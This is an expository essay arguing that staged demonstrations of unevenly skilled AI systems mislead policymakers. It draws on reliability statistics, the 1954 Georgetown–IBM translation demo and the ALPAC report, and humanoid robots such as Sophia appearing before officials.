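# How demonstrations of uneven AI skills mislead policymakers about capability

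## Uneven AI skills and what a demonstration can show

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems do some tasks very well and fail at others that look no harder to a person. Researchers call this uneven profile of skills jaggedness. It matters for public policy because few ministers or legislators test AI systems themselves. They are more likely to see a demonstration, or demo, which is a performance arranged to show an audience that a system can or cannot do something. Because a jagged system's skills don't go together the way human skills more or less do, its performance on one task is a poor guide to its performance on others. Officials may expect too much of the technology after an impressive demonstration, or too little after an embarrassing one.

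### The jagged frontier

The term "jagged frontier" dates to a 2023 study of consultants who used AI, by the management scholar Ethan Mollick and his co-authors. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, a talk from October 2025, the policy researcher Helen Toner explains the term using a set of tasks that people find about equally hard. If you draw a line around everything AI can do, some of these tasks fall well inside the line, some sit on it, and some lie outside.

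*How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* (Metz, 2026) credits Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, with coining the variant "jagged intelligence" in 2024. Karpathy complained that some things work extremely well by human standards while others fail catastrophically, and that "it's not always obvious which is which." That uncertainty misleads people more than the unevenness itself. A pocket calculator is also uneven, since it multiplies faster than any accountant but can't do the rest of an accountant's job. Watching one misleads nobody, because everyone knows where its skills stop.

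In Toner's own example, the leading models of late 2024 answered about half the questions on GPQA, a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks for comparing AI systems) made up of PhD-level questions that are hard to answer with a web search. The same models struggled to say whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice. By February 2026, the word "jagged" had reached official documents. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which governments commissioned to give themselves a common evidence base, calls capabilities "jagged" because leading systems answer expert-level science questions but have trouble counting the objects in an image or recovering from basic errors in a long piece of work.

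The gap between AI's strongest and weakest skills can be wide. Bengio and colleagues report that in July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. In March 2026, the AI researcher François Chollet released ARC-AGI 3, a benchmark of hundreds of game-like puzzles without instructions. An average, untrained person can solve all of them, according to Metz, but the leading AI systems at the time mastered none.

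### From performance to competence

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who once ran MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, explains why this unevenness misleads people by starting from an ordinary social skill (Brooks, 2017). We constantly judge what people can do from a small sample of what they have done. If a stranger in a foreign city gives us sensible directions in our own language, we expect that they can also explain how to pay on the bus. Brooks calls what we saw performance and the wider ability we infer from it competence.

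The image-labelling programs of 2017 could report that a photograph showed people playing Frisbee in a park, but they could not answer questions that a person who gave the same caption could, such as roughly how far a Frisbee flies, whether anyone can eat one, or whether a three-month-old baby can play. Brooks (2015) had made the same point about chess in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*. Chess programs on a laptop outranked every human player, but they could not explain to a learner why one kind of move is better than another.

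Inferring broader ability from a demonstration assumes that the system did X and that whoever can do X can usually do Y and Z as well. We learned the second premise from people. Metz reports Karpathy's explanation that human knowledge and problem-solving skills are highly correlated and improve together from birth to adulthood. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, likewise observes that one kind of skill often predicts similar ones in humans but not in AI. An AI system learned to do X in a different way than people do, so there is no particular reason to expect that it can also do Y and Z.

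Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) argue in *Cognitive Dark Matter* that AI progress concentrates where training data and tests are plentiful and stalls where they are thin, and that much of what people think while working, such as noticing that a plan is failing, leaves little trace in text. They asked leading models of late 2025 to build a small web application for practising three chess endgames, each with a checkmate in one move. The models wrote hundreds of lines of working code for a board with draggable pieces, but most often filled it with impossible positions. They remark that a novice programmer might have struggled with the dragging but would at least have checked that the puzzles worked.

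Brooks's Frisbee example is out of date. A 2026 chatbot that captions the photograph will also answer the questions, so skill at one task does sometimes indicate skill at a related one. This probably makes it harder to judge capability from a demonstration. When every program was narrow, an official could safely assume that a system did only one thing. Now only some of the inferences we would make about a person hold for AI. "There are gaps, and we don't always know where the gaps are," the economist Joshua Gans told Metz.

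### Displays and experiments

An evaluation, unlike a demonstration, is a test with a defined set of tasks, a scoring rule and a reported success rate. The sociologist of science Harry Collins draws a similar contrast between an experiment and a display of virtuosity. People run an experiment to find something out, and the result may not be what they hoped for. A practised performer puts on a display of virtuosity to convince an audience, and already expects it to succeed.

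One of Collins's cases comes from the nuclear industry rather than AI. In the early 1980s Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board moved spent nuclear fuel by rail in heavy steel flasks, and the public was uneasy. On 17 July 1984 the board drove a 239-ton train into a flask at 100 miles an hour in front of television cameras, and the flask held. The National Railway Museum's *Operation Smash Hit* puts the audience in the millions. Straight afterwards, the board's chairman, Sir Walter Marshall, told the cameras that anyone this did not convince was "not going to be convinced by anything" (Collins and Pinch 2002, *Crash!*).

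The viewers had seen one flask survive one collision, but Marshall drew a conclusion about nuclear flasks in general. There was better evidence for that conclusion. The board and its engineers had spent about four years running more than a hundred tests on components, models and other test pieces, ending with the crash. Tso, Vince and Young (2007), in *SMASH HIT ! MAGNOX LESSON FOR TODAY*, note that the filmed crash makes a lasting impression while the wider programme has been largely forgotten. The flasks may well have been as safe as Marshall believed, but the film could not establish that. Collins and Pinch, in *The Golem at Large*, judge that the conclusions people drew from such crash tests were less clear than they appeared.

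Collins uses the phrase "distance lends enchantment" to describe how such events look from outside. In Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Harry Collins*, he explains that the further people are from the scientific work, the more decisively right or wrong it looks to them, so outsiders can be more certain than insiders.

The Patriot missile is Collins's most striking example, with Trevor Pinch, of people becoming less certain as they looked closer, even about something as seemingly simple as whether a missile exploded on its target. In the 1991 Gulf War, American forces fired 159 Patriots at 47 Iraqi Scud missiles. The first reports gave a success rate of 100%. As US government agencies investigated more carefully, the figure fell to 60% overall, then to 25% "with confidence", then to 9% "with complete confidence". By a congressional hearing in April 1992, the count of destroyed Scuds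 was down to one in Saudi Arabia and perhaps one in Israel. Collins and Pinch warn that the low numbers include only the kills investigators could be sure of, so the true total may be higher.

Demonstrations still have value. Eckel, Ernst and Schröter (2023), in *TECH*, a journal issue on technology demos, describe them as a way to make an abstract idea concrete and to give very different groups something in common to talk about. They credit the 2016 match in which Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol with single-handedly shaping public awareness of what neural networks could do. The match was closer to an experiment than most demos, since Lee was trying to win, but it tested only one skill. Brooks pointed out in 2017 that AlphaGo could not adapt to a small change in the rules, as a good human player can.

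The Olympiad result is closer to an evaluation because the contest fixes both the problems and the scoring, but it covers only six problems in one subject. ARC-AGI 3 has hundreds of puzzles, and Chollet and the non-profit laboratory that oversees the benchmark ran the tests themselves, so the systems' developers did not choose what the public saw.

### Two calculations

Capability is what a system can do under stated conditions. Reliability is the share of its attempts at a task that succeed. A demonstration can establish capability but provides almost no evidence of reliability, and the difference between the two can be wide.

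Suppose a robot folds a shirt properly in 20% of its attempts, and its makers film ten takes. Each take fails with probability 0.8, so the chance that all ten fail is $0.8^{10} \approx 0.107$, and the chance of at least one successful take is about 89%. With twenty takes it is about 99%. The makers can then release a real video of the robot folding the shirt, but a viewer who takes the clip as typical will overestimate the robot's reliability fivefold.

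The audience at a live show sees every attempt, but a few successes are still compatible with a high failure rate. Suppose the robot folds ten shirts on stage without a mistake. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of ten clean runs is $(1-p)^{10}$. The usual 95% standard rules out only values of $p$ that make this chance less than 5%. Setting $(1-p)^{10} = 0.05$ gives $p = 1 - 0.05^{1/10} \approx 0.26$, so ten clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 26%. By the same standard, one clean run is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95%. It takes 59 clean runs to bring the limit below 5%, and 299 to bring it below 1%.

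Both calculations assume that every attempt has the same chance of success and that one attempt does not affect the next. They also assume that the shirts on stage are like the shirts at home. If the presenter chose easy shirts, we can learn even less from the ten runs.

AI systems are also less reliable on longer tasks, and a demo usually lasts minutes while a job may last days. If a task has $n$ steps and each succeeds with probability $p$, the whole task succeeds with probability $p^n$, so a system that gets 99% of its steps right will finish a hundred-step task only about 37% of the time. Mineault and colleagues find that recent models do somewhat better than this rule predicts, though still much worse than people. Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, completes half of the tasks that take a person sixteen hours. It reaches an 80% success rate only on tasks about a fifth as long,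 or roughly three hours.

How much reliability matters depends on what the official wants to know. An AI system has to get a proof right only once. Many kinds of harm are similar, since one success in five attempts may be enough for an attacker. But if a system decides benefit claims, its failure rate is almost all that matters.

### Four gaps

A demonstration tends to leave out four things that a careful evaluation would report: how the tasks were chosen, how many attempts were made, what people did behind the scenes, and how anything else would have done on the same task.

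A demonstration's choice of tasks can mislead even when every answer shown is genuine. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which AI models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States and 12% of questions about Ethiopian culture. A presenter in Washington who asked only about American life would make the system look well informed, and would have no reason to feel dishonest. Product launches have a milder form of the same problem. Mitchell notes that companies usually announce a new system with benchmarks on which it beats its competitors.

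Selection of attempts is the shirt-folding problem. What the audience lacks is the denominator, and a presenter can supply it in one sentence.

Human help is harder to spot. Someone may have rewritten the question until the system handled it correctly, thrown away the bad answers, or steered a robot from offstage. Often the help is part of the normal product. Brooks observed that search engines show several results and leave the user to pick the good one, so the best answer need not come first. Help does not spoil an achievement so long as people know about it. Bengio and colleagues report that AI systems have designed new proteins for medical use, and they add that people gave the systems high-level guidance and that a physical laboratory later validated the designs. Readers can then judge what the systems contributed, whereas without such an account they would credit the machine with the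 human work too.

The last gap is the missing baseline, the result that an older model, a rival model, a simpler tool or a person would get on the same task. Impressions are a poor substitute. In one study that Bengio and colleagues describe, experienced programmers believed that AI was speeding them up on complex coding tasks when it was slowing them down by 19%. Only a comparison with work done without AI could reveal that. The Patriot dispute also lacked a baseline. The Scuds did little military damage, but that could have been either because the Patriots worked or because the Scuds were weak.

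### Demonstrated failures

People generalise from failures as readily as from successes. In another of Brooks's examples, a shop assistant sends us to the garden tools when we asked for electrical fittings, and we don't ask that assistant again. That is sensible with a person, but an embarrassing answer from an AI has the same four gaps as a brilliant one.

Some months after AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, Anuradha Weeraman, a software engineer in Sri Lanka, told several chatbots that he needed to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away, and asked whether to walk or drive. They told him to walk. The failure was real, but Metz says it was essentially a trick question, and correct answers to trick questions do not make the news. The story also does not give the number of attempts, and repeated attempts can also make a reliable system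 look incapable. A system that answers correctly 95% of the time has about a 40% chance of making at least one mistake in ten tries, and a critic who asks 45 times has a 90% chance of seeing one.

Someone who wants a system to fail can make its task harder in ways the audience doesn't notice. Awkward wording may be enough. Mitchell describes research at Apple in which several models did much worse on simple arithmetic problems that included irrelevant details, such as a remark that five of the kiwis were rather small. And without a baseline, the audience can't tell whether people, or last year's model, would have done any better.

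Unplanned failures in a company's own demonstration are somewhat more informative. When Tesla presented its Cybertruck in 2019, a metal ball broke the supposedly bulletproof glass. Tesla had chosen the test and wanted the glass to pass, so the audience saw a failure even though the selection favored success.

A single honest success proves that a system can do a task at least sometimes, but a single failure doesn't prove that it never can. Bengio and colleagues write that results from tests for dangerous capabilities depend so heavily on the particular examples and the wording of the prompt that it is hard to show with high confidence that a system cannot do something.

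### Whether the unevenness will last

Toner suspects, for four reasons, that AI systems are not about to become good at everything, or at least not evenly. If they were, these problems would soon pass.

AI skills are uneven mainly because some work is easier to check than other work. Developers now improve models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. This works very well where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and code. It works less well for business strategy, where results may take years to appear, or for planning a child's summer. Models also lack the context for some jobs. A programmer can paste an entire code base into a model, but Toner has a colleague at Georgetown University whose work managing grants depends on clumsy portals, outdated guidance and personal relationships, which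 nobody can paste in. Some settings also contain adversaries who try to make the system fail, which matters a great deal in defence but hardly at all in a friendly research group. Finally, some work is physical, including much that looks purely intellectual. Experienced chemists, for example, tinker with their apparatus.

Toner disputes the habit of extending a trend to its endpoint and ignoring the order in which AI gains skills. She does not conclude that progress will be slow, and her view is compatible with AI surpassing people at nearly everything in the long run and causing a great deal of disruption before then.

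The opposing view is that the gaps will close. Some people expect "drop-in remote workers", systems that can do whatever a human employee does over a computer connection. Others expect AI to automate AI research and then fix its own weaknesses. Toner's favourite example is a chart by the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, which places successive models on one rising line from preschooler to automated AI researcher, as though capability were a single quantity. The economist Alex Imas made a more modest claim to Metz, saying that "the valleys in the technology are closing."

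The record of the past year supports that view. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that the most capable systems succeeded half the time on software tasks lasting just over two hours. By August, Mineault and colleagues gave a figure of sixteen hours for Mythos. Metz notes that many of the weaknesses Karpathy and others pointed out in 2024 and early 2025 have also disappeared.

AI has advanced rapidly mainly in mathematics and programming, where checking is easiest, as Toner would predict. Mineault and colleagues also find that the length of task that models complete half the time grew 240-fold between GPT-4 and Mythos, while the relation between that length and the length they complete reliably hardly changed. They believe better data on how people think could make AI less uneven. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI whom Mitchell quotes, doubts that the problem is easy to fix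 and calls the models' poor generalisation "a very fundamental thing."

Both sides expect scores to rise, so rising scores can't settle their disagreement, which is about whether skills will start to improve together. If they do, success at one task will become good evidence about the next. The results of 2026 show AI improving quickly at its weak skills, but at different speeds and in an order that few people predicted. As long as that continues, policymakers can infer little about related tasks from a demonstrated success, and a demonstrated failure may be out of date within months.

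## The 1954 Georgetown–IBM translation demonstration and the 1966 report against it

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, a computer translated Russian into English before an audience of scientists, government officials and reporters. An operator who knew no Russian punched each sentence onto a card, and a few seconds later a printer typed it out in English. The New York Times put the story on its front page the next morning. The demonstration led people to expect too much of the technology. In 1966 a committee advising three US agencies found "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". After its report, many of those people expected nothing from the technology, and American research nearly stopped.

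### Sixty chosen sentences

Leon Dostert, Eisenhower's wartime interpreter and by then the head of Georgetown University's language institute, had the idea for the demonstration. John Hutchins recounts in *The first public demonstration of machine translation* that Dostert went to the first machine translation conference, at MIT in June 1952, as a sceptic and left convinced that a small working experiment would achieve more than further theory. IBM, whose head was an old friend of Dostert's, supplied its new 701 computer and a programmer, Peter Sheridan. Paul Garvin, a linguist at the institute, worked out the rules.

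According to IBM's press release for the demonstration, *701 Translator* (1954), the machine translated more than sixty sentences. Most were short statements about chemistry, such as "TNT is prepared out of coal", that followed a few patterns. Reporters mostly quoted the others, which dealt with politics, law, mathematics and military affairs. The program had six rules and a dictionary of about 250 entries. Hutchins notes that the dictionary contained only the words the chosen sentences needed.

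### One sentence through the rules

One of the reporters' favourite sentences was *Vyelyichyina ugla opryedyelyayetsya otnoshyenyiyem dlyini dugi k radyiusu*, or "Magnitude of angle is determined by the relation of length of arc to radius." Each dictionary entry was a Russian word, stem or ending, with one or two English equivalents and up to three number codes. The first code specified which rule to apply. The program checked the other two as cues when it applied a rule to a neighbouring entry.

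The program translated *vyelyichyina* as "magnitude", its only equivalent. It split *ugla* into the stem *ugl-*, which could mean "coal" or "angle", and the ending *-a*. Because the stem's first code was 121, the program checked the second code of the next entry, where 221 would select the first meaning and 222 the second. The ending's second code was 222, so the program chose "angle". The ending's first code, 131, then made the program look back for a code 23. It found none, so it translated the ending as "of" and put it before the noun.

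The dictionary stored the verb undivided, as "is determined". The next stem, *otnoshyenyi-*, could mean "relation" or "the relation", and the program chose "the relation" because the following word's ending carried the code 25. The endings then supplied "by", "of" and "of" as before, giving "by the relation of length of arc". The preposition *k* could mean "to" or "for", and a code on the stem *radyius-* selected "to". The ending on *radyius-* would have added a second "to", but this time the program found the code 23, on *k*, and left the ending untranslated.

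The machine did compute this result, and the choice between coal and angle reflects a difference in Russian, since "of coal" is *uglya*. Many of the other codes had no such basis. Russian has no articles, and nothing about the word for "length" requires a "the" two words earlier in English. Garvin had placed the 25 so that this sentence would translate well.

The verb *yavlyayetsya* shows what would have gone wrong with other text. The dictionary listed only two of its many translations, "appears" and "constitutes", and the program chose between them by a code on the word before. "Vladimir" carried the code for "appears" because the one sentence about him says he appears for work late in the morning. But the verb is also commonly used to say what someone is, so the program would have used "appears" in translating the Russian for "Vladimir is the director" too. In another sentence, the verb's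 subject was "science", but the program used the code on "compounds". It chose the right translation only because Garvin had given "compounds" the code for it.

A larger dictionary would not have fixed this. The program did not identify subjects, or even nouns and verbs, and compared only adjacent or nearly adjacent words. Each new word therefore needed codes that worked with every word that might appear near it, and a code that corrected one pair could break another. The sentences chosen for the demonstration also contained no negatives, questions or subordinate clauses.

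### What people heard

The organisers were open about the size of the experiment. IBM's press release gave the number of words and rules, and Dostert called the event "a Kitty Hawk of electronic translation", after the place where the Wright brothers first flew. He warned that nobody could yet feed in a Russian book and get an English one out, but predicted that "five, perhaps three years hence" machines might well be translating in important fields of several languages. He estimated that a hundred rules might be enough for scientific and technical writing in general.

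Newspapers reported both the limits and the forecast. The Los Angeles Times included the figure of 250 words in the headlines of *Electronic brain may be near as translator* (1954). Kenny (1954), in the Christian Science Monitor, printed Dostert's caveats next to his prediction. The caveats did little to restrain anyone, probably because people expect a small vocabulary to grow. In *Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic translator*, Plumb (1954) wrote in the New York Times that the system had only 250 words so far, but that there were "no foreseeable limits" to the number it could store. This was nearly true, but storage was not the obstacle to machine translation.

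Readers needed to know that Garvin had fitted the codes to the sentences, and IBM came close to telling them. Well down in the release, IBM explained that when the linguists tried out their rules by hand, they first wrote sentences in Russian and then worked out how to place the codes to produce the proper English. Plumb reversed the order, writing that the scholars assembled a vocabulary and then found the rules of syntax that a meaningful statement required. By his account, the machine could translate any sensible sentence made from its 250 words.

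Reporters added some of the optimism themselves. The New York Herald Tribune predicted that the machine would eventually handle a sentence in which a woman taxies her plane on the apron and goes home to do housework. Hutchins found no evidence that Dostert or Garvin had promised this.

### Selected, but not faked

Other researchers suspected a trick. Members of the Georgetown group later replied that the program had produced the translations from its rules. Hutchins accepts this defence for the chemistry sentences, since new dictionary entries would have let the program translate many more sentences of the same patterns. He rejects it for the general sentences, because their entries and codes were made for the demonstration and could not have led to wider coverage.

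A demonstration in Teddington, England, in September 1961 was much worse. Ariadne Lukjanow, who had left Georgetown to found a company, led a group that showed excellent translations from the Soviet newspaper Pravda. The group then refused every request to try another Russian text. Hutchins calls this clear deception and says Georgetown had not approved it.

By that standard the 1954 demonstration was not a fraud. Of the four gaps that demonstrations tend to leave, the main one here was the choice of tasks, and the organisers admitted part of it. Dostert's conclusions are harder to defend. He announced that the experiment had "definitely established" that electronic translation was feasible, and a year later he wrote that it had produced "spontaneous, authentic, and clear translation" and had shown no need for human editing. A test of sixty sentences could not support either claim. When Georgetown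 set up a full research project, its staff examined the 1954 coding for a few months and abandoned it.

### Russian texts and federal money

Dostert wanted to attract funds, and he succeeded. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), whose director was a friend of his, paid for work at Georgetown through the National Science Foundation. *Language and Machines* (1966), the report of ALPAC, the committee that later judged the field, gives the fullest account of federal spending. It lists about $1.7 million for Georgetown and $19.8 million in all, including $9.6 million from the Air Force. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, thinks the true total for American translation research was nearer $12–13 million, because the list includes a good deal of computer equipment, some linguistics and the committee's own costs.

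It is unclear how much of this money the demonstration brought in. Hutchins believes that the Defense Department, the armed services and the CIA accepted optimistic forecasts far too uncritically, but this is a historian's judgement, not an official's own account. The agencies also had a reason to fund translation projects without the demonstration, because the West had few readers of Russian and a growing pile of Soviet journals. Dostert had chosen Russian for the same reason. At the 1952 conference, eighteen months before the demonstration, a Defense Department representative said that he expected his department and others to fund translation projects.

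The dates also weaken the case for a large effect. ALPAC dates the Navy's support from fiscal year 1953, which ended six months before the demonstration. The first grant to Georgetown that ALPAC lists came only in June 1956, although Hutchins describes the CIA's money as the immediate result of the demonstration. Georgetown received less than a tenth of the total. Hutchins also credits the demonstration with starting research at the University of Washington and at Birkbeck College in London, but he says both groups' leaders were working on the subject before 1954.

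Evidence of an effect is better for the Soviet Union. Dimitrij Panov, who directed an institute for scientific information there, apparently saw the system at IBM in early 1954. That October he wrote a survey of the field, which prompted the KGB to support research. Stalin's death in 1953 also contributed, by ending a prohibition on this kind of work. The American agencies would probably have paid for some research without Dostert. His demonstration may have brought the money sooner, and it directed some of the money to Georgetown and raised expectations of what the funding would achieve.

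### How ALPAC compared machines with people

By 1963 the sponsors wanted independent advice. The director of the National Science Foundation, also acting for the Defense Department and the CIA, asked the National Academy of Sciences to set up a committee. The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, or ALPAC, first met in April 1964 under John R. Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. Two of its members had worked on machine translation and become disillusioned with it.

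ALPAC first asked whether the government needed more translation, and decided that it did not. One federal service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month. A decade of machine translation research had already cost more than the government spent on translation in a year, which was around $13 million.

The psychologist John Carroll had readers rate the intelligibility of sentences from six English translations of the same Russian book on a scale from 1 to 9. Among 18 students who knew no Russian, the three human translations averaged 8.30, 8.21 and 7.36, and the three machine translations averaged 5.72, 5.50 and 4.73. In a separate study, readers of raw machine translations of physics texts understood 29% less than readers of human translations. Readers of machine translations that a person had corrected (post-edited) understood 13% less.

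Post-editing also removed most of the expected savings. The Air Force's translation centre in Ohio spent $36 per thousand Russian words on post-edited machine translation, against $33 for outside contractors. The centre took an average of 109 days per document, mostly because of queues, editing and production. Contractors usually took 65 days plus a little over a day for each thousand words. In a small trial, 23 translators averaged 8.7 words a minute whether they were post-editing or translating from scratch. The four fastest translators lost a third of their output when they post-edited, and the four slowest gained slightly more than a third.

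Raw output was much cheaper, at $7.63 per thousand Russian words against $21.60 for the cheapest human service, but it took longer to read. ALPAC put a price on the readers' time. If $C_H$ and $C_M$ are the costs of human and machine translation per thousand words, $W$ the reader's hourly cost, $N$ the number of readers, and $T_H$ and $T_M$ the hours each needs per thousand words, the saving from using the machine is

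$$S = C_H - C_M - WN(T_M - T_H).$$

If readers cost $10 an hour and took 0.16 hours to read the machine output instead of 0.08, the saving in dollars on a document with $N$ readers was $S = 13.97 - 0.80N$. The machine therefore saved money only for documents with 17 readers or fewer, but one agency routinely distributed 175 copies.

This calculation rests on two questionable assumptions. The first is that raw output took twice as long to read, as Carroll had found. The report also cites a physics study in which readers were only 21% slower, and using that figure moves the break-even point to between 65 and 85 readers. The second is that 175 copies meant 175 people reading every word, though the committee complained elsewhere about translations that nobody reads. However, readers also scored lower on comprehension with the machine output, which counts against it at any number of readers.

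ALPAC recommended that the government support computational linguistics as a science, without expecting practical translation from it. Pierce suggested $2.5–3 million a year for this. The committee also wanted money for faster human translation, better ways of measuring quality, and machine aids such as specialised glossaries.

Funding for machine translation fell gradually, and only partly because of the report. Georgetown received no funding after 1963, and Harvard's project ended in 1964. Air Force support dropped from about $2 million to $680,000 in fiscal year 1965, which ended before ALPAC delivered its findings. Projects at Wayne State University and the University of Texas continued into the 1970s. But Hutchins concludes in *Machine Translation over Fifty Years* that the report virtually ended American research for more than a decade.

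### Did ALPAC overgeneralise?

The 1966 report reprints eleven sentences from the 1954 system beside the output of four newer systems, and rightly remarks that the older sentences are easier to read. One of the newer translations, essentially the work of Georgetown's later system, translated the term for guinea pigs as "maritime piglets". Hutchins objects that the report compared a system built for a few sentences with general systems working on unfamiliar text, two of which were still experimental.

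The objection to the layout is fair, but ALPAC recognized that the old sentences were not a fair sample. It described them as "simple, or selected, text" and called such early results "deceptively encouraging". Pierce also warned that work with miniature models of language had "proved seriously deceptive in the past". The comparison made the sponsors' earlier hopes look misplaced.

Hutchins has a stronger case when he says the committee leaned towards the negative. In the post-editing trial, eight translators found the work harder than ordinary translation, eight easier and six about the same, yet the main text quotes at length a translator who disliked post-editing. The report also calls one federal service's human translations superior to the Air Force's, but the committee's statistical test on ten documents could not rule out chance as the cause of the difference.

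ALPAC judged the systems of 1964 using human baselines, scored samples and costs, which were much better evidence than Dostert ever offered. It had less evidence for its forecast. The committee said nobody could rule out that machine translation would arrive suddenly, but thought this very unlikely, partly because Victor Yngve, who led MIT's project, believed a machine would first have to "understand" the text.

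One of the four samples came from a company founded by Peter Toma, a former member of the Georgetown project, and it left many Russian words untranslated. Toma went on to develop Systran, which the Air Force installed in January 1969, just over two years after the report, at the same Ohio centre whose costs and delays ALPAC had criticised. Toma (1997) recalls that it was much better than the system it replaced and ten times faster, and Toma (1976) states that the Air Force depended on it more each year. Both are the developer's own claims, but the Air Force did renew its contracts, and NASA used Systran for the joint Apollo–Soyuz mission with the Soviet Union.

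Systran's repeat customers show that ALPAC's claim of "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation" was too strong, if "useful" means good enough for a buyer with a lot of Russian text to read. They do not show that ALPAC was wrong about its main question, because the committee had defined machine translation as useful text produced with no human translation or editing. Repeat customers are not evidence that Systran met that standard or matched a human translator. The committee had measured quality carefully at one moment, but those measurements could not support such a strong prediction about the next few years.

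The ALPAC report dealt with Russian documents for US agencies and did not cover other languages or commercial users. According to Hutchins, the general public and other scientists nevertheless took it to mean that machine translation was hopeless, and for years people kept quiet about their interest in the subject. The European Commission, which had to work in several official languages, adopted Systran in 1976 and was still developing it in 1992 (Pigott, 1993, *SYSTRAN Development at the EC Commission 1976 to 1992*).

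## Humanoid robots on stage and in parliaments, 2017 to 2026

The computer in the 1954 demonstration looked like office machinery, so the audience could judge its abilities only by its translations. People also judge what a humanoid robot can do by its body, and often by its face and voice. Between 2017 and 2026 humanoid robots appeared before the United Nations, a British parliamentary committee, a crowd of investors and a national television audience. In at least two of these cases the robot was following a script or people were operating it remotely, and some viewers didn't realise.

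### What a human shape suggests

Brooks pointed out that we judge other people's abilities from small samples. This usually works with people. Someone who turns to face you and gives a sensible answer has understood the question, and someone who can do a roundhouse kick can also carry a tray up the stairs. In a robot these abilities come from separate parts, and engineers can build one without the others. With a camera and a face-detection program, a robot can turn its head to follow a speaker even if it has no software for understanding speech.

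Most people have never met a capable humanoid robot, so they get many of their expectations from films. *Legal Status of Robots* (2018), a legal scholar's post on the RENFORCE Blog, suggested that people's views on legal status for robots might depend on whether they picture the kindly machine of *Bicentennial Man* or the deceiver of *Ex Machina*. None of the episodes below isolates the effect of the human shape, since nobody staged the same demonstration with a robot that didn't look human.

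Stage robots rely on three main techniques:

- **Scripted speech.** Somebody writes the answers in advance, and an assistant triggers each one at the right moment. The robot's speech program reads it aloud. The robot doesn't need to have heard the question.
- **Recorded motion.** Engineers record a human performer's movements and adapt them to the robot's proportions. A controller, which is a program that sends commands to the motors, then follows the recording while correcting the robot's balance. The balancing is the machine's own, but people chose the moves.
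- **Remote operation, or teleoperation.** A person elsewhere watches through cameras and moves the robot's arms, often with a headset and hand controls. The robot supplies the strength and dexterity, and the operator does the seeing and deciding.

All three have honest uses. A show may combine them with software that works by itself, and the audience can rarely tell which abilities are the robot's own.

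### Sophia in New York and Riyadh

Sophia is a humanoid robot with an expressive face, built by the Hong Kong company Hanson Robotics. On 11 October 2017 it appeared at UN headquarters in New York, at a joint meeting of the Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC) and a committee of the General Assembly. The programme (ECOSOC, 2017) set aside ten minutes for a "brief dialogue" between Sophia and Amina Mohammed, the Deputy Secretary-General. It then listed the robot as a panellist alongside its maker, David Hanson.

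Mohammed asked what the UN could do for people without internet access or electricity. Sophia replied with the novelist William Gibson's line that the future is already here but not very evenly distributed, and added that AI could help distribute the world's resources. The exchange drew "big applause", according to UN News' *At UN, robot Sophia joins meeting on artificial intelligence and sustainable development*. The next day, Scoop's *A Robot's 'Father' Discusses Progress in AI* (2017) said that Sophia could not walk but could understand speech and respond to questions using its AI.

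The dialogue had a fixed time and a named questioner, so the robot's makers could easily have prepared its answer to Mohammed, though the schedule doesn't prove that they did. Readers would naturally conclude that the robot had worked out the answer itself. Even if the software found the quotation unaided, that would be very weak evidence that it understood poverty or electricity supply.

Two weeks later, on 25 October, the journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin interviewed Sophia at the Future Investment Initiative, a conference in Riyadh. DW's *Saudi Arabia grants robot citizenship* calls the conversation "stilted". Sorkin told the robot he had just learned that it was the first robot with Saudi citizenship, and added, "I hope you are listening to me". Sophia thanked the kingdom and said it was honoured. The reply fitted news that had supposedly just arrived, which suggests that somebody had written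 it beforehand.

Korosec (2017), in *Saudi Arabia's Newest Citizen Is a Robot*, reported that Saudi Arabia was the first country to give a robot "the same status reserved for humans". This overstated the announcement. As Dezeen noted, nobody on stage discussed the details, and it was unclear whether Sophia would have the same rights as human citizens. We also can't infer from the award what any Saudi official thought the robot could do. A government could make such an announcement just to draw attention to an investment conference, without believing that the robot is intelligent.

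Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, told Delcker (2018), in *Europe divided over robot 'personhood'*, that he did not mind show robots themselves, but that taking one to the UN gave nations the wrong idea of what robots could do. He said of lawmakers, "They see this and they believe it, because they're not engineers". His worry is plausible, but he did not name a lawmaker who had been misled.

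### "Electronic persons"

Sharkey was speaking during a dispute over European law that had begun before either of Sophia's appearances in October 2017. On 16 February that year, the European Parliament had adopted a resolution asking the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to propose rules on liability for damage that robots cause.

The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) raises the concern that someone injured by a robot that learns from its own experience might have nobody to sue. Under the rules at the time, a victim could claim against a manufacturer, operator, owner or user who could have foreseen and avoided the harm, or could claim for a defective product by proving the damage, the defect and the link between them. Parliament feared that a learning robot might cause an injury that nobody could have foreseen, even though the robot was not defective.

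In paragraph 59, the European Parliament asked the Commission to study several remedies, including compulsory insurance, a compensation fund, limited liability for those who paid into a fund, and a public register linking each robot to its fund. The last was a special legal status "in the long run", under which the most sophisticated autonomous robots could become "electronic persons" responsible for making good the damage they caused. In paragraph 56, the Parliament stated that responsibility had to lie with a human for the time being.

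The last item got nearly all the attention. IEEE Spectrum's *Building Robots Without Ever Having to Say You're Sorry* suggests that people find it more fun to imagine a murderous computer than to think about robot insurance.

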